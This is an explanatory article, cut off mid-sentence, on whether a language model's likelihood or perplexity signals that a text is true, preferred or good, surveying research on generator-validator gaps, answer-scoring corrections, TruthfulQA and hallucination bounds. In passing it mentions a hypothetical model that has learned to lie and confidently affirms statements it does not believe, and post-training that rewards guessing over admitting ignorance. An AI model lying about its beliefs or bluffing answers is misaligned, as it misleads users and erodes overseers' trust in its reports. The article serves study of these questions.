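# Equating what a language model finds likely with what it should endorse

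## What does a language model's probability measure?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to any piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models, which produce answers by choosing words according to those probabilities. Several methods in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, also treat a high probability, or some quantity computed from it, as a sign that a text is true, that people would prefer it, or that it is good. This is attractive because every model provides the probabilities with very little computation and without a human rater. The substitution works tolerably well for a lot of everyday text, but nothing in the way a model arrives at its probabilities guarantees that it will.

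### Tokens, likelihood and perplexity

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, but a rare surname may take three or four. The model then uses the tokens so far to compute, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To generate text, the software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

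In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI techniques harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. *The persona selection model*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, compares a base model to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine. To continue a novel or a forum thread well, the model has to simulate the people and fictional characters in it, including science-fiction robots.

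A base model continues documents, so the most likely continuation of a question may be more questions, as on an exam paper. Developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which trains it further on sample answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for results such as code that passes its tests. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as equipping the model with knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it. Post-training also changes the model's probabilities, so an assistant and its base model can assign quite different probabilities to the same sentence.

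The likelihood of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

likelihood(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

There is usually a prompt, such as a question, and every factor also depends on it. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the answer's likelihood is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0625. Multiplying hundreds of such factors gives unmanageably small numbers, so researchers use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Here the log-likelihood is −0.69 − 1.39 − 0.69 = −2.77.

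Each further token multiplies the likelihood by at most 1, so a long text has a low likelihood even if it is ordinary. Perplexity corrects for length by dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, flipping the sign, and raising e to the result. For three tokens with a log-likelihood of −2.77, the perplexity is e^(2.77/3), or about 2.5. Loosely, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it faced two and a half equally likely tokens. Adding a fourth token with probability 0.5 halves the likelihood to about 0.031, but the perplexity only drops to about 2.4. The minimum perplexity is 1, which would mean that the model assigned every token a probability of 1.

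The figure before the last step, 0.92 in this case, is the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, which pretraining reduces. Raschka says it measures next-token prediction rather than success at tasks, though he finds it striking how well it tracks the performance that people perceive. That correlation holds across models, so a model with lower perplexity on a large body of unseen text tends to be more capable. For a single model, lower perplexity on one text than on another means only that the text was easier to predict, not that it is better.

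### What goes into the number

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a language model as a distribution that weights strings of text by their probability of occurring in a particular language. The definition does not involve truth or quality.

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) makes the gap between occurring and being true exact. Suppose that every text comes from a speaker who believes the world to be in some state w. The probability of a text z is then an average over the possible states:

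P(z) = Σ P(w) × P(z | w), summed over all w

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence z is how often one should expect to see z in a body of text. The probability that z is true is instead the sum of P(w) over the states w in which z holds. That sum leaves out P(z | w), which is how likely a speaker is to say z in state w. For example, "Tuesday comes after Monday" is true in every state that a sane speaker might believe in, but few people ever have a reason to write it.

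Grammar offers a well-studied parallel, because linguists have long wanted to use a model's probabilities to judge whether sentences are grammatical. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue that a string's probability depends on both how probable its message is and how well-formed the string is. "He went to the store" should get a higher likelihood than "Cordelia went to the store", although both are perfect English, because people write about an unnamed man far more often than about a Cordelia. The message can even outweigh the grammar. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", which Hu and colleagues attribute to how rarely people on Earth write about several moons. They still treat probability as evidence of grammaticality, but recommend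 comparing sentences that carry nearly the same message and differ by a single error, so that any difference in probability comes mostly from the grammar. Judging truth or goodness from likelihood requires an equally well-controlled comparison, which is much harder to build.

Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can also hide a single error in a long output. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study a task in which a model must copy a string of zeros and ones. They prove, for a broad class of Transformers (the architecture behind most current language models), that if a model copies some string confidently and correctly at every length, then at great enough lengths there is another string that it copies wrongly at almost the same perplexity. For example, a prompt of a thousand zeros and a prompt of 999 zeros followed by a one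 are so similar that the model's predictions hardly differ, and it writes a thousand zeros both times. The second copy is wrong, but the penalty for one wrong token, averaged over a thousand, is close to zero. Strings of this form produced the predicted pattern in a small Transformer and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

Even for a single token, perplexity mixes how often a model is right with how confident it is. Veličković and colleagues consider a simplified case in which the model chooses between two options and always has the same confidence. On their formula, a model that is right 90% of the time with 99.9% confidence has a log-perplexity of about 0.69, while a model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence has a log-perplexity of about 0.50. Someone who selected for low perplexity would choose the less accurate model.

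### Generator, validator and probe

All of this concerns the likelihood of a text. Researchers also have other methods for finding out how a model rates a particular answer to a question.

The generator score is the log-probability that the model gives to the answer when the prompt asks for one. The validator score comes from a different prompt, which shows the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is correct. It is the log-odds of "Yes" over "No", which is zero when the two are equally probable and positive when "Yes" is more probable. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property such as truth from the model's activations rather than its output. Activations are the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes a text.

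Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, applied all three to the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation. These are the results for Google's Gemma 2 9B, as plain probabilities, with "True" in place of "Yes":

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe's probability that it is correct |
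|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The generation probability ranks the correct answer higher in three pairs, the probability of "True" in five, and the probe in all eight. The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in a thousand sampled answers. Gekhman and colleagues chose this single case as an illustration, but it shows that three measures of a model's assessment of the same answers can give different results.

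This is partly because a generator has to divide a total probability of 1 among all possible answers and all ways of wording each of them. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a formula linking the two scores. They give the example of a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for it, so a good validator should accept both with near certainty, but nobody should expect a generator to produce them equally often.

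*Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes to measure a model's degree of belief in a statement by the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The paper cautions that some of the probability goes to evasive replies, and that it may not make sense to speak of a model's beliefs at all. The validator score also may not be the model's real opinion because it is still a likelihood, though of a different text. "Yes" is a token like any other, and its probability comes from the same training. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) describes a model that gave a high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting, who sang in a band called the Police, is a police officer.

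A probe, which reads a model's activations, can disagree with the answer the model gives when asked. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that probing and asking the model worked about equally well on standard question sets but diverged on common misconceptions. Researchers dispute whether a probe detects truth itself, the "truth direction" that *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) discusses.

Post-training complicates the generator score in particular. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes the probability that a text continues in a certain way, the probability that an assistant responds in a certain way, and the probability of an event that the assistant reports. Suppose an assistant must say in one word whether it will rain, and its evidence supports a 60% chance. Its best guess is always "rain", so the probability of that output could be close to 1 even though the chance of rain is still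 60%.

### What endorsement can mean

Here, to endorse a text means to judge it true, preferable or good. These judgements often coincide, so they are easy to confuse, but people check them in different ways. A text's truth depends on the facts. Preference depends on the people asked, and developers usually measure it by showing raters two answers and recording which one they choose. Whether a text is good is a question of value that neither the facts nor a vote of raters can settle alone. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses "endorse" in this moral sense. It asks models whether an action is acceptable and sorts the replies on a five-step scale from strong endorsement to strong rejection.

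A method that takes likelihood as a sign of endorsement has to specify whether it is measuring if a response is welcome, accurate, or good to give, because a response can have some of these properties without the others. If a man asks a friend whether his first novel is ready to send to publishers, "It's wonderful, send it today" may be the answer he would most like to hear, even if it is false. Instructions for opening a neighbour's lock can be accurate and very welcome to the person who wants them, but still bad to give. Evidence that likelihood tracks one of these properties therefore doesn't show that it tracks the others.

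### From likely to approved

The argument from likelihood to endorsement is rarely spelled out, but it goes roughly like this. People mostly write what they believe or approve of, and a model learns what people write, so what the model finds likely is what people would approve of.

There is some basis for equating what a language model finds likely with what it should endorse. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that a phrase's probability correlates with its plausibility. People use forks and don't eat them, so "using a fork" is a more common phrase than "eating a fork". By learning what people write, a model also learns much of what they believe about most small facts of daily life.

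But people also write things they neither believe nor approve of. Suppose a crime novelist writes a threat for the murderer that resembles the threats in many other thrillers. A base model that has learned the genre will give the threat a high probability in that scene. This prediction is correct, but it carries no information about whether the novelist approves of threatening people.

A language model can fail to learn what people wrote about a subject, even when every writer is honest. Suppose the bus to a remote village runs twice a week, and everyone who mentions it online gets this right. There may be only three such web pages, compared with a hundred thousand about buses that run every half hour. Asked about the village, the model may well put most of its probability on a half-hourly service. Post-training deliberately moves the model's probabilities away from what people wrote, since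 its purpose is to make some responses more likely than they were in that text.

The conclusion can fail even when both premises hold. Suppose a woman's mother has died and a neighbour is writing her a card. People write "Sorry for your loss" on such cards and mean it, so a model that has learned from them will give the phrase a high likelihood. But the daughter might much prefer a line about her mother's terrible driving, which has a tiny likelihood because it fits nobody else.

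## When does a high probability mean that the model judges an answer correct?

A model can give an answer a tiny likelihood and still reply "Yes" when someone asks whether that answer is correct. Endorsement here means only this judgement of correctness. To recover the judgement from the likelihood, researchers have to separate it from everything else that makes a string of words common or rare. Most proposals divide the probability of the words as an answer to the question by the probability of the same words in some other setting.

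### Right answers compete with each other

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed total of probability. In one example, from a multiple-choice test of common sense, a man wants to submerge himself in water and can use a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense. But "bathtub" is also a good answer and a far more common word, so it takes a large share of the probability even though it isn't on the list. The model may therefore give "whirlpool bath" less probability than "puddle". In another example, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" if the other option reads "U.S. of A."

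Their remedy is to divide out how likely the wording is in general:

score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral lead-in)

The lead-in is a fragment that suits any question of the same type, such as "because" for questions about causes. GPT-3, for example, gives "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM" as a completion of "The bar closed because". But people give crowding as a reason for many things, so "it was crowded" is also the more probable completion of "because" alone. Dividing each answer's probability by its probability after "because" alone puts "it was 3 AM" ahead.

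The division also makes the score less sensitive to wording. GPT-3 gives "it was 3:30AM" a log-probability of about −20 and "it was 3 AM" about −16, so the first is roughly fifty times less likely, although both explain the closure equally well. Holtzman and colleagues then reversed the order and measured how likely "the bar closed" was after each explanation. The log-probability was about −12 both times, because the model was scoring the same words. In theory, the ratio ranks answers in the same order as this reversed test.

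With the largest GPT-3, the correction was best or joint best on 10 of 16 sets of questions. It raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on one set of elementary science questions but lowered it from 74% to 63% on an easier science set. Many correct answers in the easier set were stock phrases, so the correction removed useful evidence when it adjusted for the general likelihood of the wording.

Competition between wordings can change a model's choice only if enough probability lies outside the listed options. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) give an example in which "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, leaving 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined probability with "puddle" would be only 0.45, still less than that of "whirlpool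 bath". They found that listing the options in the prompt pushes most of the probability onto them. When the prompt also included two solved examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the choices made by instruction-trained models.

But accuracy did not always rise, and for some base models it fell substantially. Dividing by the general likelihood also tended to make the strongest models in the study less accurate. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that an answer that suits many different questions has a high general likelihood, so the division lowers its score even where it is right.

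### From likelihood to belief

Synonyms are only part of the problem, because many questions have several distinct right answers. For instance, there are seven noble gases, and a model asked to name one will produce helium far more often than oganesson, even if it accepts both when asked to check them. Researchers call this mismatch between what a model produces and what it accepts the generator-validator gap. Rodriguez and colleagues, who give this example, set out to calculate how large the gap should be in a perfectly consistent agent.

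Imagine an answer key that marks every possible response to a question as right or wrong. The agent does not know which key is the true one, so it gives each key a probability. Its degree of belief in an answer y, written V(y), is the total probability of the keys that mark y right. When someone requests a correct answer, the agent draws a key according to these probabilities and then chooses one of the responses that the key marks right. Common words may have a better chance than rare ones at this second step. The probability that the agent gives y is therefore

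C(y) = V(y) × a(y)

where a(y) is the average chance of choosing y under the keys that mark it right. Now suppose that someone requests an incorrect answer. The agent draws a key in the same way but chooses a response that the key marks wrong, so the probability of y is

W(y) = (1 − V(y)) × b(y)

where b(y) is the average chance of choosing y under the keys that mark it wrong. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives the theorem:

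V(y) / (1 − V(y)) = C(y) / W(y) × r(y), with r(y) = b(y) / a(y)

The left-hand side is the validator's odds that y is correct, and its logarithm is the validator score. The derivation assumes a finite set of possible responses, each plainly right or wrong. It also assumes that the agent uses the same beliefs to answer all three prompts, never knowingly gives the wrong type of answer, and is never completely certain about any response.

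The residual r is 1 if the agent is equally inclined to say y whether y qualifies as a right answer or as a wrong one. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that r should be near 1 when the choice of words depends on how common they are, and correctness does not bias that frequency. With r = 1, some invented numbers show what the formula does:

| Answer | Probability when asked for a noble gas | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Ratio (odds of being correct) | Implied belief that it is correct |
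|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 | 97% |
| Radon | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 50 | 98% |
| Hydrogen | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 9% |

The model gives hydrogen three times the probability of radon. Radon has the higher ratio, however, because the model is even more likely to produce hydrogen, a common word, as a mistake, and it almost never produces radon, a rare word, as one.

There is reason to doubt that r is close to 1. If helium is right, it competes with only six other gases, but if it is wrong, it competes with every other wrong answer in the language, which should make b much smaller than a. If r is off by the same factor for every answer, the ranking stays the same and only the absolute values are wrong. With r = 0.01 throughout, the three odds become 0.3, 0.5 and 0.001, so radon still comes first, but the model now seems to judge even helium probably wrong. If the error differs between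 answers, the ranking can change too. For example, if r were 1 for helium and 0.5 for radon, the odds would be 30 and 25, and helium would move ahead. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate r even for relatively simple questions.

### Training a generator to match its validator

For a real model, the three quantities have to come from prompts. Post-training hardly prepares a model to give wrong answers on request, so Rodriguez and colleagues also tried a simpler substitute for W(y), the probability of the answer with no question. This is close to the correction by Holtzman and colleagues. Some preference training also uses a difference of two log-probabilities as a reward, but takes the second from an earlier version of the model.

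They tested both corrections on three tasks: following detailed instructions, writing Python functions, and naming members of a category such as furniture. For each prompt, they collected correct and incorrect responses and calculated how often a score ranked a correct one above an incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect ranking would give 100%. Without any training, the corrections raised this figure on every task. The no-question version raised it from 57.5% to 81.0% for instructions, and the wrong-answer version raised it from 66.9% to 81.2% for categories. Correlation with the validator also generally improved, although the no-question version reduced it from 0.34 to 0.22 for Python.

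One instruction was to turn a remark about uncomfortable boots into an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. The model gave a short, generic email with too few placeholders a higher likelihood than a longer one that met the requirement. Across all candidate emails for this prompt, raw likelihood ranked the correct email above the incorrect one only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Dividing each email's likelihood by its probability without the question raised this rate to 85%.

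FLORA, the paper's training method, builds this correction into training. Given two responses to the same prompt, it raises the corrected generator score of the one that the model's own validator scores higher, relative to the other. It also trains on examples with known labels, and drops pairs in which the validator's ranking conflicts with a label. The table gives the percentage of pairs in the right order after training, using the better of the two FLORA versions. RankAlign is an earlier method that matches the validator without correcting for frequency during training.

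| Task and model | No training | Labels only | RankAlign | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma 2 9B | 78.2 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 85.1 |
| Instructions, Qwen 3.5 9B | 69.3 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| Python, Gemma 4 31B | 72.9 | 84.5 | 86.9 | 94.2 |
| Python, Qwen 3.5 9B | 65.7 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| Categories, Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 | 88.1 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| Categories, Qwen 3.5 9B | 73.5 | 82.6 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

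FLORA leads in four rows and ties in one. In the remaining row, plain training on labelled examples did better than any method that used the validator. Picking the better version also makes FLORA look a little better, since the wrong-answer version reached only 60.8% in the first row, well below the untrained model. Still, the correction seems to help. When Rodriguez and colleagues removed it from the training and kept everything else the same, the figure for Python fell from 94.2% to 87.9%.

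These results concern the ranking of ready-made responses, some deliberately odd, such as correct Python functions with every variable name in capitals. The experiments did not measure whether a model's own first answer improved.

### A question mark as the baseline

Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, arrived at nearly the same ratio from research on surveys. If a pollster who cannot check the answers pays people for agreeing with each other, everyone is encouraged to give the obvious reply. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, proposed in 2004, instead rewards an answer that is more common than the respondents predicted. A later scheme, the Peer Truth Serum, pays people for matching a peer, but pays less if the answer is common in general.

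Goel's version for language models divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a lone question mark. If the question is which Dutch city houses the government, a model might give Amsterdam a high probability just because Amsterdam is the usual answer to questions about Dutch cities. The Hague has a much lower baseline, so even a modest probability after this question is a sign in its favour.

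Goel tested the score by having models choose among the answers supplied with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 37% to 58% for the largest Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and from 36% to 52% for the largest GPT-2. But it fell sharply in some categories. For the smallest Llama 2, it dropped from 75% to 8% on misinformation and from 86% to 29% on logical questions, such as whether all real numbers are real numbers. The approved answer to many of the misinformation questions is "I have no comment". That reply could follow almost any question, so it has a high baseline and therefore a low ratio, the side effect that Wiegreffe and colleagues describe.

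Part of the improvement on TruthfulQA may come from the test itself, in which the false answers tend to be the familiar phrases. Goel noticed that giving the baseline still more weight, until the question hardly mattered, could appear to raise the score further. A method that nearly ignores the question cannot be measuring what the model believes about it. But the ratio also helped on a more ordinary test, choosing the right ending for a short story, where it raised the largest Llama 2's score from 77% to 85%.

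### What follows from what

The evidence for these ratios is mostly that they work on tests. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* describes text as the product of speakers with beliefs, and contains a proof that text probabilities can reveal one aspect of meaning, entailment. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true whenever x is.

The simplest case has speakers who pick at random among the sentences they believe. Let P(xy) be the probability of saying x and then y, and P(xx) the probability of saying x twice. Then x entails y exactly when

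P(xy) = P(xx)

If x is "John has two cats" and y is "John has a cat", anyone who believes x also believes y, so after saying x they are as likely to say y next as to repeat x. The result changes when x is "John has a cat" and y is "John has two cats". Some speakers believe that John has exactly one cat. They might say x twice, but they would never follow it with y, so P(xy) is smaller than P(xx) and the test correctly finds no entailment.

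People do not choose true sentences at random, of course. A second theorem covers cooperative speakers, who try to tell the listener something new in few words. For them, x entails y exactly when

P(xy) / P(x, then stop) = P(yy) / P(y, then stop)

In words, y is as redundant after x as it would be after y itself. The proof assumes a model that has learned the probabilities perfectly, which is a strong assumption. Estimating them by counting sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word examples and 10¹⁷ for ten-word ones. A language model can extrapolate to sentences it has not seen, but the test depends on texts that say the same thing twice. People rarely write such texts, so a model could have a low perplexity overall and still estimate their probabilities badly.

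Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The score distinguished entailment from its absence well above chance on several large collections of sentence pairs, and models that predicted text better tended to do better at this too. But the direction was usually the opposite of what the theory predicts. Under the theory, speakers avoid a sentence that already follows from what they have said, whereas the models generally gave such sentences higher probabilities than others. The predicted direction held for a few constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or".

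The probable cause is the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. Merrill and colleagues searched ordinary writing for sentences that followed from the five before them, and found that 0.2% to 1.9% did, depending on the source. They estimated that speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000. People restate things, for instance when they explain them. So the probabilities did carry information about meaning, but someone who trusted the theory would have interpreted it backwards. The noble gas formula has a similar weakness, because it also depends on an assumption about how a speaker chooses among acceptable things to say. Even a perfect entailment test would show only what follows from a sentence, not whether the sentence is true.

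### Asking for a yes or no

A more direct approach, used in *Are language models rational?* to measure belief, is to ask the model whether a statement is true and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This avoids most of the competition between wordings, but a model can also agree by saying "yeah" or "indeed", so the full proposal counts every way of agreeing or disagreeing. The result is the model's credence, or strength of belief, in the statement.

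This definition doesn't guarantee that a model's credences are consistent. A model that learned from people who contradict each other could have a credence of 0.6 in both a statement and its negation. *Are language models rational?* treats this as a failure of rationality and explains why with an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. We can measure the inaccuracy of the two credences by squaring the distance of each from the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and adding the squares. Whichever statement is true, the credences of 0.6 score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, while two credences of 0.5 would score 0.50, which is more accurate. Inconsistent credences are also a problem for the theorem by Rodriguez and colleagues, which assumes a single set of beliefs behind every prompt.

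The argument only applies to something that aims at the truth. A base model's internal states serve to predict text, and for that purpose a false picture of the world is not a defect if it predicts text well. For this reason, *Are language models rational?* denies that base models in general have beliefs, but allows that post-training that rewards truthful answers might create them. Even then, the method captures only what the paper calls revealed belief. A model that had learned to lie would assign a high probability to "yes" for statements it did not believe.

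### When the belief is wrong

Even if a corrected score recovers exactly what a model believes, the belief may be false, because the derivation doesn't use any facts about noble gases. A model that is confused about chemistry might give hydrogen a probability of 0.30 when asked for a noble gas and 0.03 when asked for a wrong answer. The odds are then ten to one, and the formula correctly gives the model's confidence in this wrong answer as 91%. A model that has learned a widely repeated falsehood could produce the same pattern. The validators in the FLORA experiments were not especially reliable either. Before training, they classified between 60% and 88% of the responses correctly, depending on the task and model.

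Recognising an answer takes less learning than recalling it, which is a fairly good reason to trust a validator more than a generator on matters of fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated material, they lost the ability to produce the facts much faster than the ability to confirm them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on real facts with moderate coverage online, such as the scores of older basketball games.

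Davidson and colleagues then changed the disease's cure and trained the models only on sentences stating the new one. When asked to name the cure, the models switched to the new one and almost stopped mentioning the old one. But when asked to check an answer, they accepted both. Nothing in the training indicated that the old answer no longer held, and real news seldom spells this out either. In this case only the generator was up to date, so training it to match the validator could bring the obsolete answer back.

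A model's output and its later judgment of that output can agree without either being right. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured this agreement in ten leading models by asking each one to produce something with a given property and then judge whether its output had that property. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answered the rewritten question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 on this test and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13.

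They then compared each model's overall consistency with how often it repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after allowing for differences in benchmark performance. Ten models are too few to establish why, and the result covers only medicine. But a model that firmly holds a mistaken view would plausibly write the mistake and then approve it on review.

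## Why do models state likely answers that are false?

A false answer can have a high likelihood for at least three reasons. People may repeat the falsehood so often that a model learns it as the normal thing to write. The true answer may be so rare in the training text that the model never learns it and produces something typical instead. Developers' tests may also reward a guess over "I don't know", so that post-training makes guessing more likely. Training on more text of the same kind would help with rare facts but not with popular myths.

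### Falsehoods that people repeat

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the model's training text. They asked versions of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model's answer was "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless. The largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck, which is a better prediction of what people write after such a question.

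To build the test, Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped the ones it consistently got right. This left 437 questions, to which they added 380 similar ones without trying them on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is truthful. A person with internet access answered 250 of the questions and was truthful on 94% of them. GPT-3 was truthful 58% of the time with its best prompt, but many of those answers were evasive. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

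Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J, an open counterpart of GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than a version one-sixtieth of its size. Lin and colleagues had expected this, because a larger model learns its training text more closely, including the myths. But they had chosen many of the questions because a large model got them wrong, so odd phrasing might have caused the result. To test this, they wrote questions with the same syntax about ordinary facts, and the larger models did better on those.

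They also ran a multiple-choice version, which compared the likelihoods that models assigned to true and false answers. No model did significantly better than random guessing, and the larger ones again did worse. This is about as direct a test as possible of whether likelihood indicates truth, although the questions were chosen to make likelihood misleading.

These scores describe the models of 2021. In a 2022 follow-up, Wei and colleagues found that truthfulness starts to rise again beyond a certain model size. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training has also reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers.

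### Inferring what kind of author is writing

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) suggests how a model might assign a higher probability to a true answer than to a more common false one. Authors who are reliable on one subject tend to be reliable on others, and they may share habits such as a formal style. A model can predict text better if it infers which type of author wrote it. When the text seems to come from a reliable author, the model can continue it as that author would, even on a subject where most people are wrong.

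If this hypothesis is right, a little training on true answers should make a model more truthful about everything else. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, a small assistant model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers reduced the rate to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not raise it.

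Some of the gain may come from the test, in which "no" is often the right answer. On a separate collection of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the rate of true answers only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%. So there is stronger evidence that models generalize from training on false answers than from training on true ones.

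Joshi and colleagues also tested the idea with training text they fully controlled. They invented several authors and arithmetic operators, and gave each operator a true meaning and a false one. If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, a truthful author usually writes that 3 and 2 give 5, and an untruthful author usually writes 1. The researchers trained a small Transformer on these equations, each labelled with its author.

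In one version of the training text, authors A and B were truthful about all four operators and author C about none. In the other, each of the three was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. Both versions also included authors D to G, whose equations used only three of the operators. Author G was truthful about all three, and D about none. The experiment tested what the model would predict for these authors when their equations used the fourth operator.

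When the training text included the consistent authors, the model predicted true results for G and false ones for D. Without them, its predictions showed no clear pattern, and it tended to predict false results even for G. The training text contained the true meaning of every operator in both cases. But in the second case it had no group of authors who were right about everything, so the model had no basis for inferring from G's record that G would also be right about a new operator.

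This experiment shows only a limited amount about truth, because Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true. Swapping the labels would leave the experiment the same. The model learned which authors agree with each other. In real text, reliable authors agree partly because they describe the same world, but authors can also agree on false claims, as astrologers do about the character of Libras. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the model might group authors by superficial features.

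### Facts too rare to learn

Some false answers don't come from anything people wrote. Kalai, who co-wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible inventions hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues explain them by linking two tasks, generating a text and judging whether a text is valid. Divide all plausible responses into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. Let err be the probability that a base model generates an error. Now use the same model as a judge. Half of the texts it has to judge are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked evenly from E. The judge accepts a text if its likelihood is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If J is the share of texts that it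 misjudges, then

err ≥ 2J − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of real text that does.

The judge can fail in two ways, and each implies that the model generates errors. First, it may accept errors. Every error it accepts has a likelihood above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a tenth of all possible errors, the model must generate them with a total probability of more than a tenth. Second, it may reject valid text. If a tenth of real text falls below the cut-off, so does a tenth of the model's output, give or take δ. Very little of this output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid responses and each one below the cut-off has a likelihood of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding the errors from both cases gives the bound, which has a factor of 2 because valid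 text and errors each make up half of the text being judged.

Suppose a model has learned only that a certain person's birthday is a date, and gives all 365 dates the same probability. One response is valid and 364 are errors. Each date has a likelihood of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects everything and is wrong about half the texts. Since δ is zero, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

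A model that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model is badly miscalibrated. It always outputs the same phrase, while the real text contains dates, so δ is close to 1. Pretraining tends to reduce δ. If responses above the cut-off make up a larger share of the model's output than of real text, lowering their probabilities reduces the pretraining loss.

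Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model has to guess by building on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala. It uses a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded a hundred sightings and twenty are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in a training set appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays are not in the set. A calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions overall wrong.

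The exact statement is weaker when there is little data. With N training examples and a share s of facts that appear once, it is

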